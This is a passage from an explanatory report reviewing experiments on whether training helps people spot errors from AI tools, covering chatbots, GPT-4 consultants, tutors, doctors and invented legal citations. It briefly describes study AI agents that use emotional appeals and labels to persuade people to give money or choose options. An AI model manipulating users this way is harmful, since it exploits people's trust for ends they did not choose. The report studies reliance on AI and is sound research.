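The experiment also did not measure over-reliance as an editor would encounter it, because the poor prompts mostly led to vague or incomplete answers and no errors were planted for pupils to find. Clerc and colleagues left checking answers against outside sources out of both the workshop and the test. Their strongest result is that trained pupils asked the chatbot for more when its first answer was likely to be inadequate. This would help an official who gets an incomplete summary, but might not help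 one whose summary contains a false statement.

Pupils' questionnaire ratings of their own views and knowledge of AI had almost no correlation with their final scores and did not reliably predict how they handled the prompts. An employer that evaluates its course by asking staff how much they learned may therefore find out little about how they behave.

### Learning by playing a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to make the explanation more engaging. They built LLMimic, a game in which the player acts as a language model being trained. The player first picks likely next words, then imitates sample answers, and finally chooses between two acceptable answers according to a scoring system. Wrong choices raise an error score on the screen. After each question, a short note explains an idea such as hallucination, and some of the material shows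 how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Participants rated their own AI literacy and then talked to one of three AI agents. One agent asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third helped them book a hotel and labelled some options "Featured".

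People who played the game rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video. Their odds of doing what the agent wanted were also 42% lower, with a plausible range from 1% to 66% lower. Odds are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who didn't, so if 40% of the video group had given in, the estimate would correspond to about 28% of the game group, a drop of 30% rather than 42%.

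This is a real change in behaviour, from an experiment with far more people than the Estonian one, though the effect could be very small. But being persuaded is different from accepting wrong output. Someone who declines to give to charity hasn't necessarily found an error, and the featured hotel may have been a good choice. Fan and colleagues therefore can't calculate rates of over-reliance or under-reliance.

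Players showed an encouraging sign of becoming more discerning about which requests to resist. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than viewers did ($72 versus $63 on average) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 versus $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused, so the comparison is no longer between random groups.

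Beliefs about AI seem easier to change than reliance on it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had capacities such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people replicated this effect, but the paper describes the effects on reliance only as "nuanced". A course that convinces staff to see the tool as enhanced predictive text may therefore change what they believe about it more than how they use it.

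### Why the results differ

The content of training may matter more than its length. Chiang and Yin told participants when the AI was likely to do worse, which gave them a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others. The Estonian text warned that ChatGPT's mistakes appear unpredictably, even in the simplest problems. That is a fair description of the model, but it doesn't help readers pick out the wrong answers, so the obvious response is to trust every answer a little less.

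In Puppart and Aru's study of 36 students, the trained group's acceptance of wrong answers from ChatGPT was 7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, and its acceptance of right answers was 18 points lower. A general aversion to ChatGPT is a reasonable explanation. Puppart and Aru doubt it because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance was lower in the trained group, and with so few students the two underlying effects could well be the same size. They recommend that future courses also describe the tasks at which the model is reliable, which would give people grounds for accepting output as well as for rejecting it.

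In a specific lesson on an editing tool, staff might learn that the current version tends to change "may" to "is" when it simplifies a sentence, but rarely misspells a name. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that AI literacy courses could give users plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, because a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means little to an ordinary person. They have not tested this idea.

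People also need some way to check the output. The Estonian text recommended asking the same question several times, asking for the reasoning, and verifying facts elsewhere. These methods were of little use in the test, because students saw only a screenshot and couldn't ask ChatGPT again, its reasoning was already shown, and the puzzle, about the ages of four fictional people, contained no facts to look up. Students had to follow the argument line by line or solve the puzzle themselves. The experiment therefore measured whether the text made them better at judging mathematical arguments, which is a lot to expect from four minutes' reading.

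Microsoft (2024), in a review of research on reliance, argues that when output is harder to verify, people put less effort into evaluating it and instead judge it by its fluency, its length or how quickly it appeared. With an editing tool, a person can check an invented title quickly, but checking a summary for omissions takes longer. Explanation seems most likely to help with errors that are quick to check, because a person who knows what to suspect also knows how to find out whether it is wrong. These experiments did not compare the two kinds of error.

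The task may also make training look more effective than it would be at work. The Estonian students had to answer "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" before they could continue, which prompted them to question every answer. An editing tool usually shows a finished paragraph without any such prompt. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that people who write with AI want to be productive and to work without interruption. People may not remember a lesson in the middle of a draft, even if they could recall it when a questionnaire stopped them after every puzzle.

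Timing could have a similar effect. Puppart and Aru's students started the puzzles straight after reading about ChatGPT's failures, and may have guessed that some of the answers would be wrong. Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. None of the three experiments can show whether the extra suspicion or the knowledge fades first over months of daily use after a course.

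## Does practice on real mistakes work better than explanation?

Users who catch an editing tool's mistakes may learn which kinds of output tend to go wrong. They can't learn this from a general warning, because it applies equally to every sentence.

Suppose the tool suggests 100 edits to a report, and ten are wrong. Eight of the ten are among the 20 edits that simplify a research finding, and the other two are among the 80 edits to grammar and layout. The user has time to check 20 edits. If she knows only that the tool makes mistakes, she might pick 20 at random, and on average two of them would be wrong. If she knows from practice that the tool makes most of its mistakes when it simplifies findings, she checks those 20 edits and finds eight errors.

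In their review, Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction between general warnings and cues about where an AI system tends to fail. They found the cues more promising, although few researchers had tested them. Users can learn where a system tends to fail by encountering the failures themselves or by reading a description of them.

### Training on a faulty spacecraft

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from research on industrial control, years before language models. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent readings, but they also had to do two small side tasks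 at the same time.

The researchers warned every student that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The experimenter gave this second group feedback on which faults they had detected. In the test, which had 14 faults, the aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and a later one, and misdiagnosed the last.

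| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice had a large effect on the first missed fault. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19 to 81 percentage points, but even 19 points would matter to a spacecraft's crew.

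The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, because the students who had only received the warning had by then experienced a failure themselves. The training therefore helped mainly by letting students experience their first failure in practice instead of during the test. Editors might benefit for longer. Students in the simulation could eventually see a fault they had overlooked, because it pushed a reading far outside its normal range. But an invented reference can go unnoticed in a published briefing for years, so an editor who misses her first error may never find out and learn from it.

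The training made no measurable difference to how people responded to the false diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues had expected this because of an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. In both experiments, people became more careful about the kind of failure they had met. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs.

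When an editing tool leaves a finding out of a summary, the omission is similar to a missed fault, since nothing on the screen prompts the user to look for it. A wrong edit is more like a false diagnosis. If the comparison holds, staff who practise only spotting invented references may learn to check references but still overlook omissions and changes of meaning.

About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis did so even though they had checked every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The others had checked only some or none. Students who rejected the diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. More careful students may also have understood the system better, so the extra checking may not fully explain the difference.

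The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The 74% who followed the false diagnosis fit that conclusion, but the drop from 80% to 18% is harder to reconcile with it, unless "prevent" means eliminate. "Simple practice" may also mean something different from practice on failures. Someone who spends months using a tool that nearly always works mostly practices accepting its output.

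### Describing where a model fails

An employer could look for the tool's weaknesses and describe them to staff, which would be quicker than waiting for each person to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea with 225 people recruited online. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite photographs or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer and a description of the AI's weaknesses.

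The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control its mistakes. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten from two weak categories, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. The description appeared beside each item from a weak category, so people read it while judging the item and did not have to remember it from a course. It gave the AI's accuracy for that type of item, or the rate at which the AI confused two types.

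| Task | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Did descriptions help people correct the AI in its weak categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points higher | No clear effect in either category |
| Satellite photographs | No clear difference | No clear effect in either category |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points higher | Yes, for the woodpeckers only |

These results are less favourable to the descriptions than they look. To isolate the descriptions' effect, we have to compare people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions to people who saw the answers alone. The difference in overall accuracy between these groups was not large enough to rule out chance in any of the three tasks. For the woodpeckers, people with descriptions did better than people who saw only the AI's answers, but so did people with no AI at all, so the descriptions seem to have undone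 harm caused by the AI's wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say this experiment improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three domains.

The woodpecker description probably worked because people who knew that the AI confused two species could look at the bird again and see which it was. With fake reviews, people working alone were right only 56% of the time, so a hint that the AI might be wrong gave them little to go on. In one category of reviews, the AI was right only 20% of the time, and the description included that figure. People could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but the descriptions produced no clear gain there.

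A lesson on an editing tool can use either kind of description. "The tool often drops 'may' when it simplifies a sentence" is like the woodpecker description, because the user can compare the original sentence with the simplified one and look for the word. "The tool is unreliable on employment law" is more like the description of the reviews, because it helps only a user who knows the law or has time to look it up.

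People may also need practice before they can use a description. In the review task, participants with descriptions started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, but became more accurate than them later. Their accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points per item, or about 18 points over the whole task. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. Some participants also worked out the AI's weaknesses themselves. One who had no descriptions noticed that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could get the subtype wrong.

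Software can also choose the examples. Cabrera and colleagues describe a method by Mozannar and colleagues that finds groups of similar items around a model's failures and uses examples from them to teach people how the model behaves. This could reveal weak spots that the developers had not noticed, whereas a written description can cover only patterns that someone has already found. A trainer with a log of errors from a pilot could combine the two approaches by naming the most common pattern and then having users find several examples of it.

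### Does the skill last without the help?

The people in the bird experiment could see their descriptions throughout, whereas users who take a course must later apply what they learned without help. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a trial that tests people after such help has ended. It involved 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational institutions in Chongqing, China.

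The students worked on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions. Some classes used a chatbot, some used a set of prompts called TRACE, some used both and some used neither. TRACE leads a student through five steps: define the decision, review the evidence, assess the alternatives, clarify the criteria, and then act and update the decision. The prompts became shorter each week until only a final cue remained.

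After the prompts were removed, both groups that had trained with the chatbot received the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some were sound, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. To score a point, a student had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a judgement that fitted the case and explain it adequately. This test is stricter than asking only whether students accepted or rejected the advice, because they could not score well just by being suspicious.

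The registry entry contains no results, but it does show some weaknesses. Xiong registered the trial only after it had finished, so readers can't use the registration to confirm that the main outcomes were chosen in advance. In one of the tests with AI advice, 114 of the 120 students who had trained with both the chatbot and TRACE took part, compared with 103 of the 120 who had trained with the chatbot alone. This difference could make TRACE look less effective than it was if the missing students were weaker, or more effective if they were stronger.

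The trial also assigned whole classes to each condition. If the correlation within classes were 0.05, the 120 students in each condition would provide only about as much information as 62 students assigned individually. Because both chatbot groups practised with AI, the trial can show whether a structured procedure adds to practice, but not whether practice works better than explanation.

### Ten fake emails at a California hospital system

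The closest large-scale workplace test of learning from mistakes comes from simulated phishing. Employers send staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a lesson on how to recognise such messages. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of these exercises in 2023 with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*).

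The hospital system randomly assigned employees to one of five groups. Everyone received one email a month, from a set of ten. Four groups received different lessons when they clicked, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. The fifth group saw only an error page.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked: no lessons | Clicked: average of the four lesson groups |
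|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

On average, the lessons reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, which is about one fewer click for every 58 emails. The study included so many employees that this is unlikely to be chance, but the benefit is small.

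One reason is that few people received the lessons. In a typical month, only about 10% of employees clicked, and 44% never clicked in the eight months. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, including on the many people who never saw a lesson. Over half of visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than 24% of the lessons.

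Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, whereas those who completed more static lessons were more likely to click. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the interactive lessons caused the reduction. Employees decided for themselves whether to finish, and those who did may have been more conscientious and less likely to click anyway.

The hospital system also required a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes. Employees who had taken it within the past month were no less likely to click than those who had last taken it over a year earlier. This is discouraging for annual refreshers, but everyone compared had taken the course, so the result could also mean that its benefit lasts for years. Ho and colleagues think this is unlikely because, in earlier studies, people's scores on security tests fell back to their original level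 within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

Other workplace trials have been no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees at another organisation, where people who received lessons after clicking on phishing emails went on to click more often than those who received none. In a later, smaller study, Lain and colleagues found that lessons helped slightly, but an email warning of consequences for further failures worked just as well. The lessons may therefore have helped mainly by reminding people about phishing.

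### From suspicious emails to edited text

In the phishing trial, employees who didn't click received no lesson, although many of them clicked later. Employers training people to use editing tools should therefore give everyone practice on errors, not only those who fail a test. Employees in the trial could also close the lesson page immediately. Requiring users to find an error before they continue would prevent that, though it wouldn't guarantee that they learned anything.

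The difficulty of the fake emails also mattered far more than the training. Click rates ranged from about 2% to 31%, depending on the email. An employer who tested staff with the vacation email in spring and the password email in autumn would see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Scores on planted errors could also change without any learning if one test contained an invented law and the next a subtly overstated finding.

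Phishing training differs from training for editors in other ways. Scammers can keep inventing new stories, but a model's errors may follow patterns that are useful to learn until the next version. Employees can often reject a suspicious email just by reading it, while an editor may need to find and read a source. The phishing trial also counted only failures to reject phishing emails, so an employee who ignored every email would have had a perfect score. Ho and colleagues don't report how many genuine messages the trained groups ignored. Their 1.7-point result is a reason not to expect much from brief lessons, but it doesn't show how well practice would work for editors.

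### When errors become rare

Practice may matter more as tools improve, because users will meet fewer errors in their ordinary work. In the spacecraft experiment, the aid gave nine correct alarms and then missed a fault, which most of the students who had received only a warning also overlooked. After missing a second fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students still followed it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without it.

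None of these experiments compared rare errors with frequent ones, so they can't show how much rarity itself contributes. Signal detection theory, a standard way to model decisions under uncertainty, suggests that it could contribute a lot. In this model, a reviewer weighs how suspicious each edit looks and rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and both kinds count equally, she should reject an edit only when its appearance is at least this many times more likely for a wrong edit than for a right one:

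(1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of edits that are wrong. The threshold is 1 when half are wrong and 99 when one in 100 is wrong, so at the lower error rate a reviewer needs very strong grounds to reject an edit. The table shows results for a reviewer who would catch 84% of errors if half the edits were wrong. Her ability to tell correct edits from wrong ones is the same in every row.

| Share of edits that are wrong | Errors she catches | Right edits she rejects | Errors that get through per 1,000 edits |
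|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 34 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

With the better tool, the share of wrong edits falls from 10% to 1%, and published errors fall from 54 to nine. But the reviewer now catches only one error in ten, so her approval adds little protection. In this model she is using the threshold that minimises her mistakes, so the low catch rate needn't mean that she has become lazy.

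She should use a lower threshold if an error does more harm than a lost edit. If it did 99 times as much harm, and 10 of 1,000 edits were wrong, she would again catch 84% of the errors, but she would also doubt about 157 of the 990 correct edits. Looking up every edit she doubted, at three minutes each, would take her roughly eight hours. An organisation that publishes drug doses may consider that reasonable, but it would have to set aside the time for her to do it.

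Planted errors could make users more alert simply by making errors more common. To raise the share of wrong edits from 1% to 5%, an organisation would have to plant about 42 errors for every 1,000 edits. If the reviewer adjusted her threshold accordingly, she would catch about three of the ten real errors instead of one, and wrongly reject about seven correct edits instead of fewer than one. She would also miss about 29 of the planted errors, all of which the organisation would have to remove before publication. A reliance drill with one planted error in 1,000 drafts would barely change the threshold, so any benefit would have to come from what the user learned when she failed the drill.

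Practice could do more if it made users better at telling wrong edits from right ones. Suppose training raised the reviewer's catch rate from 84% of errors to 93% when half the edits are wrong. When only 1% of edits are wrong, she would then catch about 49% of errors instead of 10%, and would wrongly reject only about one right edit in 1,000. The organisation could do all of this training on sample documents, without planting errors in real work.

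It is not known whether practice can improve an editor's judgement that much. The spacecraft students learned to look for a kind of failure they had already seen, and people who knew which woodpeckers the AI confused could correct it. Both results suggest that the practice texts should contain several kinds of errors typical of the tool, and that users should have the sources they need to recognise them.

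## Do trained professionals still let errors through?

Professionals still let errors through, even though their subject knowledge, paid experience and reputations should make them harder to mislead than the students and online volunteers in many of the experiments so far. Sometimes this happens on tasks that most of them can do correctly without AI, and one experiment suggests that a lesson in using the tool can make the problem worse.

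### Consultants with and without a lesson in prompting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a firm that hires about 1% of applicants. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of them (373) worked on a problem that the researchers designed to be hard for the model.

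They had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet seemed to be enough, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Someone who pasted the instructions and the material into the tool would tend to get the wrong brand. An editor faces a similar problem when the tool summarises a report's main table but misses a footnote that reverses the table's meaning.

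A random third of the group worked without AI, and another third had GPT-4. The rest had GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering, which means phrasing instructions so that a model gives better output. The overview used videos and documents to show effective ways to use GPT-4.

| | No AI (129 people) | AI (119) | AI and prompting overview (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
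| Average time on the task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average score for persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Because chance decided who was in which group, about 84 in every 100 people in each group would presumably have found the right brand alone. In the group with AI and the overview, only 60 did. So at least 24 in every 100 gave a wrong answer that they would have got right without the tool. The plausible range for that gap runs from 14 to 35 percentage points, which is large even at the lower end. (The abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives the average loss for the two AI groups as 19%, but it is 19 percentage points, or 23% fewer correct answers.)

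The table counts final answers, so it doesn't give over-reliance rates. But errors that people would have avoided working alone fit Hunter and colleagues' narrower definition of over-reliance.

Graders who didn't know which brand was right scored the AI groups' recommendations as clearer and more persuasive, even among the 105 people who chose the wrong brand. The comparison among those 105 is less reliable, because the people who went wrong without AI may differ from those who went wrong with it. If it holds, a manager who judges a junior colleague's paper by the quality of its argument would be more likely to approve an error when AI helped to write it.

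The experiment included only one misleading task, which the researchers had tested and adjusted to make sure the model would do badly, so it can't show how often such tasks occur at work. The consultants were early in their careers. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well find the right brand. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often consultants go wrong today. Still, the experiment showed that able and motivated people did worse with a fluent wrong answer in front of them than with none.

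### Can learning to use a tool raise reliance on it?

The group that saw the prompting overview was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the group that had the same tool without it. This difference could be due to chance, since its plausible range runs from 22 points lower to 1 point higher. The overview group also finished almost five minutes sooner. The evidence for this difference is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 45 experiments.

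The overview did teach people something useful. The other 385 consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Graders gave their work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 alone, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. The gain from adding the overview is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

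An employer that looked only at the shoe tasks would therefore conclude that the lesson worked. Suppose a firm's staff do 1,000 tasks, and 50 are misleading in the same way as the brand problem. At the consultants' error rates, people without AI would get about 8 of those 50 wrong, people with the tool about 15, and people with the tool and the lesson about 20. The lesson would also improve the other 950 by about 3%. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the five extra errors do, and managers would notice the improvement long before the errors.

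A lesson in prompting could raise reliance in at least two ways. Better prompts may produce a more complete and polished answer, which gives the reader less reason to go back to the interview notes. Or the lesson may make people more confident in the tool because they feel they understand it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested neither explanation. The overview group's recommendations scored slightly higher for persuasiveness than those of the group with the tool alone, which fits the first explanation but could be due to chance.

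The overview covered how to use the tool well, and the researchers do not describe any practice in finding its errors, so it would be wrong to conclude that training in general makes people careless. The overview was closer to a product demonstration than to the spacecraft students' practice on failures. The review by Blanchard and colleagues lists it among the interventions that point users to riskier kinds of content, but that description seems too generous for materials on effective prompting.

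However, workplace courses such as the Australian government's do teach prompting. A trainer could reduce the risk by ending the prompting lesson with a task where a good prompt still produces a wrong answer, and asking people to find the error by checking the sources. Nobody has yet compared prompting lessons with and without such a task.

### Doctors who had all learned about AI

The consultants' lesson was brief and concerned prompting. Doctors trained in AI would be a better test of whether education protects people, and researchers in Pakistan recruited such doctors for a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares the diagnoses of doctors who received some erroneous recommendations from a language model with those of doctors who received error-free ones. The doctors could choose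 whether to use the model, as they could in a clinic. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50 and states that the graders did not know which group each doctor was in.

Every doctor in the trial had AI training. A lower score among those who received wrong advice would therefore show that trained doctors can be misled, but not whether the training had helped them. Suppose the wrong advice lowered their scores by 10 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 20 points, the training halved the damage. If they would have lost 10, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 5, it did harm. To find out which was true, the trial would also have needed untrained doctors, some given correct advice and some given wrong.

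With only 50 doctors, the trial could also miss a drop in accuracy that would matter a great deal to patients. If half received correct advice and half wrong advice, a simple comparison of average scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the average doctor with correct advice scores higher than about 79% of those with wrong advice.

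### Tutors and lay people judging the same answers

Comparing professionals with lay people can at least show whether the two groups handle AI advice differently. For *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by naming the pupil's effort instead of saying "good job". Everyone first completed a module on effective praise, so they had training in the subject but not in AI.

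Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with an answer from GPT-4. The answer appeared alone, with a written explanation, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both the explanation and the highlighting. The researchers selected the responses so that the AI was right 80% of the time. They also made sure that its first five answers in each round were correct, so that early errors would not make people lose confidence in it.

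| Share of judgements that were wrong | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was wrong: without seeing its answer | 52% | 54% |
| Where the AI was wrong: after seeing its answer | 70% | 80% |
| Where the AI was right: without seeing its answer | 25% | 22% |
| Where the AI was right: after seeing its answer | 18% | 11% |

The second row gives the over-reliance rates and the fourth the under-reliance rates, averaged over the four rounds with AI. Chen and colleagues' overall averages also include the round in which nobody saw an AI answer, so they are lower for over-reliance (66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for lay people) and higher for under-reliance (19.5% for tutors and 13.1% for lay people).

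Tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than lay people did, but they also rejected more of its right ones, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time when it was right and 70% when it was wrong, a difference of 12 points, compared with 10 points for lay people. When people judged the responses without seeing the AI's answers, the corresponding differences were 23 and 24 points. Seeing the answers therefore roughly halved both groups' ability to distinguish cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

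The tutors' scepticism lowered their overall score. With AI, they were right 72% of the time and lay people 76%, while accepting every answer would have scored 80%. If both groups kept catching errors and rejecting correct answers at the same rates, the tutors would make fewer mistakes than the lay people only with an AI that was wrong more than 42% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, as here, the tutors' caution is worthwhile if accepting an error does at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. This threshold is much lower than the one for the Estonian students' training, and many organisations that publish advice to the public would meet it.

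These results are limited evidence about professional expertise. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the lay people 39, and without AI the tutors were no more accurate. The groups differed in more than training, so something else may explain the tutors' scepticism. The correct answers were also partly a matter of opinion, since two experienced tutors labelled the responses and a specialist in learning settled their disagreements. A senior editor who is better than the public at spotting overstated claims might do better than these tutors.

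### Invented citations in court

Many of the documented failures involve lawyers, because their errors come before a judge and an opponent with a motive to check. Blanchard and colleagues cite two from 2025. In *Ko v Li*, an Ontario judge identified false citations generated by AI and ordered the lawyer to explain why the court should not find contempt. In December, a federal court in Oregon dealt with false authorities in *Couvrette v Wisnovsky*. Courts treat such filings as the lawyer's professional failure to verify, which the software's faults do not excuse.

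Looking up a case before citing it is basic legal work, so these lawyers did not need an AI course to know they should do it. The people behind the invented sources in the Canadian health report and South Africa's draft AI policy did not need one to know they should check their sources, either.

An international database of court cases with hallucinated material contained 1,434 entries by mid-May 2026. Because new cases keep arriving, Blanchard and colleagues infer that awareness, policies and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip. The inference is reasonable, since the new cases show that guidance doesn't stop every error, but the count can't show how well guidance works.

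To calculate an over-reliance rate, a researcher would need to know how many invented citations lawyers received from their tools, including those they caught and deleted. Court records contain only the ones that lawyers filed and somebody noticed. Suppose lawyers at one firm receive 200 invented citations in a year and file 20, while those at a larger firm receive 2,000 and file 100. The larger firm would appear in the records five times as often, although its lawyers let through 5% of invented citations and the smaller firm's let through 10%.

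The total can also rise for reasons unrelated to how carefully lawyers check. More lawyers may be using AI, or judges and opponents may have started looking up every citation.

Knowing which lawyers had taken a course wouldn't be enough to show whether the course worked. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 lawyers have taken a course that halves the risk of filing an invented citation in a given year from 2% to 1%. The trained lawyers would produce 95 cases and the untrained ones ten. A newspaper could truthfully report that about 90% of the cases involved a trained lawyer, even though the course had halved the risk. Misreading such figures will become common as training becomes mandatory, because almost every failure will then come from someone with a certificate.

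Individual cases are still useful to an employer because they show that a particular kind of error can get past a qualified person, and they provide realistic material for practice. Finding out whether the lawyer doubted the citation, looked it up or ran out of time would be more useful than counting another case.

### Did they lack knowledge?

Lack of subject knowledge can't explain most of the consultants' additional errors, because people from the same firm found the right brand 84% of the time without AI. It explains more of the tutors' errors. Where the AI was wrong, the tutors would have been wrong roughly half the time on their own, so many of them could not have corrected it however carefully they read.

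The consultants probably did not know where the tool would fail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of a model's abilities a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model may do one task well and another badly even when the two look equally hard to a person. Good results on one part of a job can then lead people to trust the model on the next. This explanation is plausible, but no group in the experiment learned in advance that GPT-4 was weak at combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Such a warning might have worked, since most consultants could solve the problem themselves.

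People who suspect an error don't always act on it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 people answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Some hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway. Those who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without reading the task properly. The participants weren't necessarily professionals, but summarising an article is close to editing.

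### Did they lack time?

The consultants had time to spare. They could move on as soon as they finished, and those with AI chose to stop 7 to 12 minutes sooner than those without it. The consultants also had reasons to do well, because the weakest 5% lost recognition that counted towards their annual bonus and the firm told supervisors about the best 20%. A senior manager confirmed that the firm does not assess how many hours someone spends on work delivered on time.

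People can therefore accept errors even without time pressure. The consultants may have made mistakes because they stopped early, or the tool's answer may have seemed so complete that they saw no reason to continue. Either way, a longer deadline would have helped only if they had used it to read the interview notes.

Spending more time did not reduce the tutors' over-reliance on the AI either. When its answer came with a written explanation, they took about 10 seconds per response instead of 6, but their over-reliance rate rose from 66% to 75%. They apparently spent the extra seconds reading an argument for the wrong answer. An employer that gives staff more time for review should therefore also tell them to spend it reading the source, not the tool's explanation.

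Time pressure could still make professionals miss more errors. Chen and colleagues leave to later research whether busy teachers working late at night would follow the AI without reading its explanations. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that AI's effects may differ where people earn more by working faster. Neither experiment varied the deadline. An employer could do so by giving the same text with planted errors to two random groups, one with 15 minutes and the other with 30. If both groups missed the same errors, longer deadlines alone would not solve the problem.

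### Did they trust the tool because their employer supplied it?

The consultants used a platform built for their firm, in an exercise the firm had helped design. They could reasonably have assumed that the tool suited the task, as the recruiter Sarah did in the British government's scenario. But both AI groups used the same platform, and nobody used GPT-4 under another name, so the experiment can't show how much the employer's endorsement contributed.

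Blanchard and colleagues say researchers have seldom studied how an organisation's branding affects users' trust in AI. They note that an organisation may warn users about errors while promoting the same tool as reliable or already vetted, and that the promotion may cancel the warning. They also cite a survey of knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. The survey relied on self-reports, and the link could run in either direction, since someone who rarely checks the output has few chances to lose confidence in the tool.

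An employer can also be held legally responsible for errors made by the tools it chooses. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave misleading information, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. A press office would probably get little sympathy if it blamed the software for an error in an AI-assisted leaflet it had published.

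### Did they think somebody else would check?

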